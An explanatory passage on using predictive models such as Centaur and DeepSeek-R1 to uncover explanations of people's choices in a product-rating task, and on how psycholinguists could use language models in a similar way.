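Prediction can also help researchers find an explanation. In one example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. From these choices, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule explained people's choices better than the rules in the original study, but Centaur still predicted them much better. The rule had an AIC of 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, where AIC is a measure of fit that penalises complicated models and lower is better.

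The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A new formula that weighed both the experts' reliability and the majority view scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and a person can read and understand it. The formula provided the explanation, and the researchers used Centaur to find that the first rule had missed something.

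Psycholinguists could use language models in the same way, by looking for sentences where a model predicts people's judgements and a linguistic theory does not. They wouldn't need to treat the model as a theory, and the method would partly address Dingemanse and Cuskley's (2026) warning to linguists, in *For robust research, center values, not technology*, against treating any new technology as a "magic bullet". However, only data from people can reveal sentences that the model and the theory both get wrong.
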